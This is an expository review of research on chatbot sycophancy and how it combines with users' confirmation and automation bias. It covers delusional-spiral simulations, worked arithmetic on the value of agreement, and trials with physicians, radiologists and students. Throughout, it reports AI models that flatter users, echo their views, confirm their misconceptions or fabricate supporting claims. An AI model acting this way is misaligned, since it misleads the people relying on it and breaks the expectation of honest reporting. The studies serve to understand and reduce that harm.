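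A more serious weakness is that nobody did the task without AI, so the experiment can't show whether consulting the chatbot was worse than working alone. The random version shows how people do with an ideal source of examples, but people working alone would have had to think of their own triples. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, discuss the same rule, three even numbers. They point out that a person who believes the rule is "increasing by two" can find the mistake with a positive test, because 1, 3, 5 fits the belief and gets the answer "no". Batista and Griffiths' participants could not try 1, 3, 5, and the triples in the table's first, second and fourth rows always obeyed the rule.

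The confirming group's confidence rose, as the model predicted, but by much less than an ideal user's would have. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100. There are 125,000 triples of even numbers, but only 48 in which even numbers rise by two. If someone believed that the chatbot picked at random from all the triples that obey the rule, a single new example such as 8, 10, 12 should multiply the odds of the narrow rule by about 2,600 and make her almost certain. The confirming group saw two new triples, and their confidence rose by only 9.5 points on average. Some were already confident and had little room to rise, but others may have suspected that the examples were not random.

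It is also unclear whether GPT-5.1 chose confirming triples because of sycophancy. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar rule-finding tasks to 11 LLMs, which proposed their own triples and had no user to please. All 11 mostly tested triples that fitted their current guess. GPT-4o tried one contradicting triple for every four that fitted, almost the same ratio as Wason's unsuccessful students. The models that reasoned step by step found the rule 42% of the time on average, and 56% when the researchers prompted them to consider opposites or a complementary rule. A chatbot may therefore confirm a user's guess because it uses a positive test strategy itself. This would mislead the user just as sycophancy would, but training the model to disagree more often might not fix it.

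### A model of a whole conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation over many rounds to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long exchanges with chatbots. The user in the model is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe (the truth) or dangerous. Each round has four steps.

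1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 60% of rounds.
2. The bot privately collects some facts about the question. In the simulations it collects two, and each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact.
4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

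The sycophancy rate, $\pi$, is the probability that the bot's choice in the third step is sycophantic. A sycophantic choice is whichever claim would most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true. Otherwise, the bot picks one of its facts at random and reports it accurately. If she changes her mind in the next round, a sycophantic choice supports her new opinion, since the bot has no long-term aim of persuading her of anything.

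Chandra and colleagues also studied a truthful bot, which can choose among its facts but can't make any up. Suppose the bot has two facts: a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user says she is worried about vaccines, a truthful sycophantic bot reports the allergic reaction. A bot that can fabricate might instead claim that the study found a link.

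The naive user assumes that the bot is impartial. The informed user knows everything about how the bot works except the value of $\pi$. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then uses the replies to estimate both $\pi$ and the answer to her question.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 sycophancy rates. The user always began undecided. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. The table compares the rate of these spirals with the rate for an impartial bot, which was very low but not zero.

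| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that can fabricate | Above the impartial rate at every tested $\pi$ from 0.1, reaching 50% when $\pi$ is 1 | Much lower than for the naive user; above the impartial rate when $\pi$ is 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from 0.6 |
| Truthful bot | Lower than with fabrication, but above the impartial rate from $\pi$ = 0.1 and rising | Lower than for the naive user, but above the impartial rate from $\pi$ = 0.2 and rising |

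The figure is 50% because the bot's replies contain no information about the world when $\pi$ is 1 and it can fabricate. The naive user ends up certain of whichever opinion she states first, and she is equally likely to start with either.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that fabricated claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, which helps separate the effect of agreement from that of falsehood. This bot also caused spirals in naive users, but at every rate above zero it caused fewer than the sycophantic bot did. Random errors partly cancel over time. A sycophantic bot's errors tend to support the same conclusion, because the user's next opinion depends on what the bot has already told her.

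Chandra and colleagues used the SycEval experiments to estimate that $\pi$ is roughly 50% to 70% for real models. In their model, $\pi$ covers only the cases where the bot picks its claim solely because it supports the user. The estimate is probably too high, because most of the changes that SycEval counted as sycophantic corrected a wrong answer. The simulations are better evidence about how the harm arises than about how common it is.

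### Why knowing about sycophancy is not full protection

A user who knew for certain that a truthful bot was always sycophantic could correct for it. If it agrees with her, she can conclude only that at least one of its two facts supported her opinion. That happens 84% of the time if she is right and 64% of the time if she is wrong, so agreement should multiply the odds in her favour by about 1.3 instead of 1.5. If it disagrees with her, both facts must have been against her, and the odds against her should rise by a factor of 2.25. She should therefore give agreement less weight than usual and disagreement more, which is the opposite of what confirmation bias would lead her to do.

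The informed user in the simulations doesn't have that certainty. A long run of agreement could mean the bot is sycophantic, or that it is impartial and she is right, and she has to judge both possibilities from the same replies. A bot that can fabricate is easy to recognize when $\pi$ is high because it supports whatever she says. A truthful bot has to disagree when neither of its facts fits, so it looks more like an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why informed users spiraled more often with truthful bots than with fabricating ones.

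The remaining risk for informed users is small because it has a mathematical limit. If a user starts undecided and her assumptions about how the bot works are correct, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood can't exceed 1 in 99. This limit applies to the average over the values of $\pi$ she considered possible, so the chance can be higher at some values. With these likelihoods, even an impartial bot causes such a spiral in a little under 1% of conversations. The paper's large effects all depend on a user who is wrong about her source, although its title refers to ideal Bayesians. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

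Other researchers have made different assumptions about users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a rival model in which people discount the sycophancy they expect. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) extends the work on spirals to networks of users who also influence each other.

### Whether people notice missing evidence

Real people are probably a mixture of naive and informed users. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran an experiment with a source much like the truthful sycophantic bot, although it was a simple computer program rather than a chatbot. Participants estimated the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only when needed to show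 at least three.

In one task, the first number was 150, so almost everyone guessed "above". They then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, where the average is 70, so the best estimate with all six is 110. Participants who saw only the selected numbers gave an average estimate of about 119. In a comparison group, the program displayed a 70 for each missing number, and the average estimate was about 110.

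Like informed users, the participants knew how the program chose the numbers, and they had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. Many still estimated as naive users would. About half of the participants used a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the numbers they couldn't see or ignored them completely. Many seem not to have thought about the missing numbers at all. Telling participants the right answer after each round did not help, but an on-screen reminder about the missing numbers roughly halved the error.

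This suggests that people can know chatbots are sycophantic and still not apply that knowledge to a particular reply. Ordinary conversations should be harder than Enke's task, because a user doesn't know how many facts the chatbot left out or what rule it used to select facts. But people know more about their own lives and jobs than about random numbers, which may help them notice what is missing.

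### Adding confirmation bias to the conversation

Economists modelled the human side of the problem long before chatbots. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) describe a person who receives a series of impartial signals about which of two hypotheses is true. Each signal is right with probability $\theta$. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis she currently favours, she misreads it as support with probability $q$, and she doesn't realise she does this.

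If $q$ is greater than $1 - 1/(2\theta)$, she may become permanently certain of a falsehood even with unlimited evidence. When $\theta$ is 3/5, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the threshold is one misreading in six. When $q$ is one in four, 18% of people end up certain of the wrong hypothesis. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth, though some may first believe the falsehood for a long time.

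A calculation that appears in neither paper can put this bias into a conversation with a sycophantic bot. Take a naive user who is 60% sure of the falsehood, and Chandra and colleagues' truthful bot with two facts per round. Call a fact misleading if it points to the falsehood and contrary if it points to the truth, against her leaning. Each fact that she counts in full moves the log odds of the falsehood by $\ln 1.5$ in one direction or the other, so $\ln 1.5$ is a convenient unit. If the bot reports a misleading fact with probability $m$, and she gives contrary facts a weight of $w$, her average movement towards the falsehood in the next round is

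$$m - w(1 - m)$$

An impartial bot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, so $m$ is 0.4. For a bot that is always sycophantic, $m$ depends on what she says. In the 60% of rounds when she states the falsehood, it reports a misleading fact unless both of its facts are contrary, which gives a probability of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. In the other 40%, it reports a misleading fact only if both are misleading, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Together these give

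$$m = 0.6 \times 0.64 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.448$$

An unbiased user has a $w$ of 1. Suppose the biased user gives contrary facts three quarters of their proper weight. This figure is for illustration and does not come from an experiment.

| Bot | User | Average movement towards the falsehood in the next round | Chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Unbiased | −0.20 | 1% |
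| Impartial | Biased | −0.05 | 10% |
| Always sycophantic, truthful | Unbiased | −0.10 | 27% |
| Always sycophantic, truthful | Biased | +0.03 | 42% |

In the third column, either problem alone slows her learning, but the two together move her towards the falsehood on average. This happens even though the two effects do not compound in the statistical sense on this measure. The bias adds 0.15 to the movement and sycophancy adds 0.096, which would take it from −0.20 to +0.046 if they simply added up. The actual figure is slightly smaller, at +0.034, because a sycophantic bot reports fewer contrary facts, which leaves the biased user with fewer to discount.

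The last column follows the conversation for as many rounds as it takes. To simplify the arithmetic, the biased user in this column misreads one contrary fact in eight as support, as in Rabin and Schrag's model, instead of giving every contrary fact less weight. The average effect on her next step is the same. One in eight is below that model's threshold of one in six, so with an impartial bot she would always recover eventually, even if she first became 99% sure of the falsehood.

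The biases do compound on this second measure. Adding their separate effects predicts a 36% chance that she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, but the actual chance is 42%. This conclusion again depends on the scale, because combining the separate effects in terms of odds would predict 79%.

The extra harm comes from feedback, because as the user grows surer of the falsehood, she states it more often, and the bot responds with more misleading facts. An unbiased user who talks to the sycophantic bot still moves towards the truth on average if she is less than about 71% sure of the falsehood, but moves away from it if she is surer than that. The bias lowers this threshold to about 56%, so a biased user who starts at 60% is already past it.

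These results depend on the chosen numbers. At 60% confidence, the sycophantic bot moves her the wrong way only if she discounts contrary facts by more than about 19%. If she discounts them by more than a third, she moves the wrong way even with an impartial bot. With the original discount of a quarter, the bot has to be sycophantic in at least about 60% of rounds to move her the wrong way, so an occasionally sycophantic bot would only slow her movement toward the right answer at this stage.

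The result also depends on her starting on the wrong side. If a user is 60% sure of the truth and has no bias, she moves towards it by 0.20 per round with an impartial bot. This increases to about 0.30 with either the bias or constant sycophancy, and to 0.38 with both. Since the combination can keep a user in a false belief but also help her reach a true one faster, its overall effect depends on how often people's initial leanings are wrong.

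## Why a model's agreement is taken for an independent check

In Batista and Griffiths's model, the user mistakes evidence made to fit her own guess for independent evidence. The same mistake explains why sycophancy and automation bias don't cancel out when a manager defers to a chatbot that agrees with her. Sycophancy affects which answer the chatbot gives, and automation bias affects how much she trusts that answer, so she gets her own view back and trusts it as she would trust a machine's.

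### What agreement is worth

Suppose the manager answers yes/no questions, such as whether a candidate will still be in the job after a year. She is right 70% of the time, and the model is right 80% of the time when the prompt doesn't include her view. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56% of the questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 62% of the questions, and are right on about 90% of those. The model's answer also differs from hers on 80% of the questions she gets wrong, which gives her a chance to catch those errors.

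Now suppose the model repeats her answer on a random half of the questions and answers the rest as before. As a share of all questions, both are right on 35% and both are wrong on 15% in the repeated half, compared with 28% and 3% in the other half. They now agree on 81% of the questions, but when they agree, they are right only 78% of the time. The model's answer differs from hers on only 40% of the questions she gets wrong.

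More generally, let $\lambda$ be the share of questions on which the model repeats her answer, and $m$ its accuracy on the others. When the two agree, the odds that she is right should go up by a factor of

$$\frac{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,m}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

This factor is 4 for the impartial model and 1.5 for the one that echoes her half the time. When the model disagrees, it can't be echoing her, so $\lambda$ drops out and the odds that she is right should fall by a factor of 4 in both cases. However, the sycophantic model disagrees less often.

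| Share of answers that repeat hers | Questions on which they agree | Accuracy when they agree | Her errors that the model disputes | Model's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 66% | 87% | 72% | 79% |
| 25% | 72% | 83% | 60% | 78% |
| 50% | 81% | 78% | 40% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

Echoing the user lowers a model's overall accuracy much less than its value as a check. A model that echoes her half the time is still more accurate than she is, and if she adopts its answer whenever it disagrees, she is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% alone. But if she believes the model is impartial, she will be 90% sure when it agrees and 63% sure of its answer when it disagrees, which averages 85%. Her accuracy has risen by 5 points and her confidence by 15. If the model always echoes her, her accuracy doesn't change and her confidence rises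 by 20 points.

A more accurate model would not solve this. If the model still echoed her on half the questions but was always right on the rest, the answers they agreed on would be right only 82% of the time.

How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. Rough estimates from Zuo and colleagues' simulated patients ranged from 10% to 61%, and at 10% the loss is small. The 90% figure for an impartial model is also optimistic, since Shi and colleagues found that people and models often err on the same questions even when neither has influenced the other.

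The manager could detect the echo by counting how often the model agrees with her. She is right on 70% of the questions, so a model that was never wrong would agree with her on only 70%. Agreement on 81% should therefore make her suspicious, but only if she knows how often she is wrong. If she doesn't, she could conclude that she and the model are each right about 90% of the time, because two independent judges that accurate would agree on 82% of the questions. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites a related result by Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues. People who judge a source by how well it matches their own reasoning come to trust like-minded sources too much, even if that reasoning is only slightly biased.

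### Advisers chosen because they agree

Psychologists tested something close to the echo before chatbots existed. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in measured amounts of food, such as a cup of yogurt, then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. On half the trials, they read in an on-screen heading that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they read that the estimates were among the closest in the pool to their own first estimate. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes these details.

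With 100 estimates to choose from, three will lie close to almost any reasonable guess, so their closeness is very weak evidence that the guess is right. Participants still became more confident when they saw estimates chosen for closeness, but not when they saw random ones. They bet on the accuracy of their final answers 58% of the time after the chosen advice and 42% after the random advice. Yet their answers were more accurate after the random advice, as Yaniv and colleagues reported in a 2008 conference abstract.

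Yaniv and colleagues think that people attend to whether opinions agree and neglect how the opinions came about. As a result, people put some trust in uninformative agreement and undervalue independent opinions that conflict. The manager would make both errors if she felt reassured by the chatbot and merely confused by a colleague who preferred the other candidate.

Yaniv's participants, like Enke's, knew how the researchers had selected what they saw. Chatbot users usually don't, so the effect could be stronger in a conversation. But the participants saw three opinions that agreed with theirs, whereas a chatbot provides only one.

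Yousif, Aboody and Keil studied agreement that comes from a single source in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). In their first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four optimistic articles that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

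Agreement was 15 points higher than in the third group among people who read about four experts, and 13 points higher among those who read about one. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Inattention doesn't explain this, because the pattern was the same among participants who later identified every source correctly.

These readers may be partly justified, because four journalists who rely on the same expert may have checked that she is good. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with essays about a Swedish tax proposal, written by students who could not have verified anything, and gave every group the same six facts. The results were much the same, with increases of 12 and 11 points. In another experiment, people discounted repetition when the claim concerned something a witness could see directly, so they can reason about shared sources.

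The defence applies to chatbots too. A user may assume that the model checked her claim before endorsing it, and with an impartial model she would often be right. But a sycophantic model repeats her own view back to her, so its agreement is no more independent than that of several people who all cite the same expert.

### Why agreement gets less scrutiny

People could catch a model's errors by checking its answers, but checking takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

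When the chatbot disagrees with the manager, she has to work out who is right, but when it agrees, she sees nothing to correct and can stop. If she investigates only the disagreements, she will miss every case where both are wrong. In the worked example, those cases make up 6% of all questions with the impartial model and 18% with the model that echoes her half the time. Her habit would be reasonable with the impartial model, but would leave three times as many errors with the one that echoes her.

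Cheng and Reshidi show that this habit can also give a company a reason to make its AI sycophantic, even when nobody rewards agreement itself. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, but the AI may be less reliable on the user's topic. The user judges the AI's reliability from its answers, and the company wants the user to think it is as reliable as advertised.

If the user never checked the AI's answers, the company would do best to exaggerate them. A reliable AI has good evidence of its own and depends less on what everyone already believed, so its answers tend to be further from what the user expects. The company can make a less reliable AI look more reliable by moving its answers further from those expectations too. If the user checks all answers equally often, the company still gains by exaggerating, though less.

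The result changes if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. A check tends to hurt a less reliable AI, since its answers are usually further from the truth. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what she expects, and its best policy is then sycophantic for at least some answers. This is a theory about incentives, and Cheng and Reshidi offer no evidence that companies train their models this way. They also note that checking surprises can be sensible, for example if people blame her only for errors that make her depart from the status quo.

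### Wrong advice and trained physicians

Advice can mislead experts even when it has nothing to do with their own views. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI). The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them received the original, error-free recommendations. The other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

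Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. About 70% of the participating physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

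These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors made no difference to those cases, the adjusted gap on the other three would be about 28 points. The comparison group's correct advice may have raised its scores, so the trial can't show how much worse the physicians given the planted errors did than they would have done without advice. It also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. A later trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the effect.

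An older experiment found a much larger effect. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

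| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. As Sánchez notes, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can follow wrong advice, but not a reliable estimate of how often they do so at work.

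An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Missing a cancer in this way is an error of omission, like the manager's failure to check a licence that the chatbot never mentioned. The study was small, but unlike the other two studies, it compared AI advice with no advice.

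In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be largely ordinary deference to advisers. An AI would still differ from most human advisers in how readily people can consult it and how often it agrees with them.

### Experts who kept to their own view

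Advice has less effect on people who have already made their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, this time seeing predictions from an AI image-analysis model. Roughly half the predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

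The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of genetic test. Experts who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), while experts who had been wrong followed it to the right side in 29. Otherwise, the experts seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the AI was correct.

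By this count, following the AI across the threshold did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Both results can hold because a large improvement far from 25% doesn't affect the first measure, while a small change near 25% can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

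The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. The rate must be higher among experts who started out right and saw a wrong prediction. Some of the 38 might also have crossed the threshold without any AI, since people's estimates vary between sessions and no comparison group repeated the task unaided.

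The final estimates gave a weight of about 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.44 as anchoring, but it isn't clearly a mistake, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good way to reduce error and would give each a weight of 0.5. Better evidence of a problem is that the AI still influenced the experts when its predictions were poor, though less strongly, and that its weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when the experts were short of time.

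*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of benefit and resistance in people's responses to LLM advice. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered medical exam questions, read an analysis that one of eight models had written in advance, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and on average only 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong.

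When participants started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. When they started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they switched to the right one only 36.4% of the time. They resisted bad advice well partly because they resisted advice in general. Their confidence rose in 35.9% of cases and fell in 5.1%.

Participants who changed their answers explained why, and 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers coded showed deference to the AI as an authority. But participants wrote these explanations after learning the correct answers, so some may have been excusing a mistake or justifying a success.

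This resistance makes an echo more harmful. In the worked example, the model can improve the manager's accuracy only on questions where it disagrees with her. If she ignores most of its objections but takes comfort from its agreement, she loses most of that improvement and keeps the unwarranted confidence.

### Searching after the answer

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people correct this overconfidence when they have time to investigate. Their two experiments used questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, because most participants would know little about these subjects. Every question had two possible answers, and the models answered 75% of the questions correctly.

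In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. They gave a guess and their confidence in it, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Only 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly after the conversation, fewer than would be expected from coin tosses. In 20 of these 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. This method depends on the model being inconsistent, so it may work less well with newer models.

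Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The second experiment allowed much more checking. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, gave a new probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer.

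Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so hours of research did not, on average, improve on copying the model. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them beat all 106 assisted participants, with about 90% and 88%, and two scored below 60%. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is not firm, but the wider spread is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answers pulled participants towards the same score.

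The research raised confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers even among the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues quote one participant who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose a participant starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer. If her search would expose a wrong answer 60% of the time, finding nothing should raise her confidence to 88%. If it would expose one only 10% of the time, her confidence should rise to 77%. Many of the searches were probably weak tests, because these participants were novices in difficult fields and experts judged that only 39% of the research questions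 GPT-4 suggested were likely to help.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, which is plausible but not certain. GPT-4 may have failed on questions where the online evidence is itself misleading, and that evidence could have persuaded people even if they had never seen GPT-4's answer. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare how research changes people's confidence in the same wrong answers with and without the AI's endorsement. Both experiments used old models, and copying a more accurate one would lead to fewer errors on average.

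### Who answers first

The order in which the person and the model answer determines which of them can copy the other. If the manager forms her view first and tells the chatbot, it can echo her and give her false confirmation. If she asks for its recommendation before she has a view, it has nothing to echo, but she may anchor on what it says. If she does, her later agreement with the chatbot is partly a result of having seen its answer.

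The same arithmetic applies to anchoring. Suppose she adopts the model's answer on half the questions and judges the rest independently. The two again agree on 81% of the questions. Their shared answer is right 84% of the time, compared with 78% when the model copies her, because the model is more accurate than she is. Her own accuracy rises to 75%, but she catches only 35% of the model's errors, compared with 70% if she judged every question independently.

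If a user settles on an answer and doesn't share it until the model has replied, neither can copy the other, and their agreement regains its full value as a check. Several of the experiments worked this way, so they are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, where people often tell the model what they think before it answers.

| Experiment | Who answered first | Could the advice depend on the participant's view? |
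|---|---|---|
| Yaniv and colleagues, calorie estimates | Participant | Yes, on half the trials, but the advisers were people |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversations | Participant | Yes, if the participant revealed it to the model |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | Participant | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, medical exam questions | Participant | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Participant, two weeks earlier | No |
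| Qazi and colleagues, diagnoses | Each physician decided when to consult the AI | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | AI | No |

None of the experiments with AI advice varied sycophancy. In most of them it could not occur, because the advice was the same whatever the participant believed. It could have occurred in the conversations with GPT-3.5, where the model might have repeated a guess that the participant typed in. The researchers did not measure how often this happened. Only Yaniv and colleagues varied how closely the advice matched the participant's own view.

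## Experiments that vary how much the model agrees

To measure what sycophancy does to people, researchers need to change how much a chatbot agrees while keeping everything else the same. They usually give one model different system prompts, which are standing instructions that the user doesn't see. One group of participants talks to a version instructed to validate them, and another talks to a version that corrects or challenges them. The choice of that second version strongly affects what the results mean.

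### Novices debugging with a chatbot that confirms their mistakes

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with a measurable result. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two short programs that trained models, one to predict people's incomes and the other to predict wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program. In the income program, for example, one class had ten times as many cases as the other. Each student worked on one program with a high-sycophancy chatbot and on the other with a low-sycophancy one.

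The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They also rated 12 statements about it on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). After 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot, they rated the same statements again.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. In each, an extra model read the student's message first, used the task's solutions to list the student's likely misconceptions, and passed the list to the model that wrote the reply. In the high-sycophancy version, the replying model also had instructions to be sycophantic. The low-sycophancy version had no further instructions, because the list alone tended to make the model correct the student.

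The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% meant no better than the broken one and 100% meant as good as a version with every error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 5% with the high-sycophancy one. The 5% average was not significantly different from no improvement. Students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on them about equally often, but the high-sycophancy chatbot confirmed far more of what they said. Students followed unhelpful advice for about 47% of their work with it, compared with 3% with the other chatbot.

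The effect on beliefs was smaller. The low-sycophancy chatbot moved students' wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the high-sycophancy one left them roughly where they were. The data are better evidence that the high-sycophancy chatbot failed to correct misconceptions than that it reinforced them, which is how Bo and colleagues describe the result. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many correct beliefs they held at the end, but they did differ in how confidently they held them.

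Sycophancy reduced this confidence-weighted accuracy by about 22 points among lighter users of LLMs, while the regression implies a loss of only about 4 points among heavier users. Experience with chatbots may protect somewhat against sycophancy, but the regression has no separate term for heavy use, so it would also show this pattern if heavy users did better whether or not the model was sycophantic.

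Bo and colleagues report that 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Of these, 12 noticed no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed differences in things like formatting or tone. The other seven students described something related to sycophancy, such as a lack of alternative ideas. Some students blamed their own questions for the poorer replies. On average, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

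One student's reaction to the low-sycophancy chatbot looks like confirmation bias. The student believed that the income model could not be overfitting (fitting its training data too closely) because it used only six features. The chatbot corrected this, but the student ignored its suggested fix and later gave it a low reliability rating because it had disagreed.

The 44-point performance gap probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy. Most chatbots have no answer key, so they would miss some of the mistakes that the low-sycophancy version corrected. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses. In pilot tests, students who made open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed little about what they believed, and the two chatbots gave similar replies.

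### How often models take the user's side

Personal disputes rarely have an answer that anyone can check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans did.

News reports interpret this figure in two ways. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats it as a relative increase, meaning that a model is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. The Decoder gives the gaps between the models and humans in percentage points. On 3,027 general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports that models did so 48% more on average. The models' average rate would be about 58% if the increase is relative, or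 87% if it is in percentage points.

The paper's chart supports reading "49% more often" as a difference of 49 percentage points. Its bars show each model's difference from the 39% human rate. A matching chart for another set of questions shows differences from a human rate of 0%, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. On this reading, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did, so "49% more often" understates the gap. Individual models' endorsement rates ranged from 77% to 94%.

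These rates exclude replies that did not clearly endorse or reject the user's action. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 questions were counted, so the 87% does not mean that models endorse users in 87% of all conversations.

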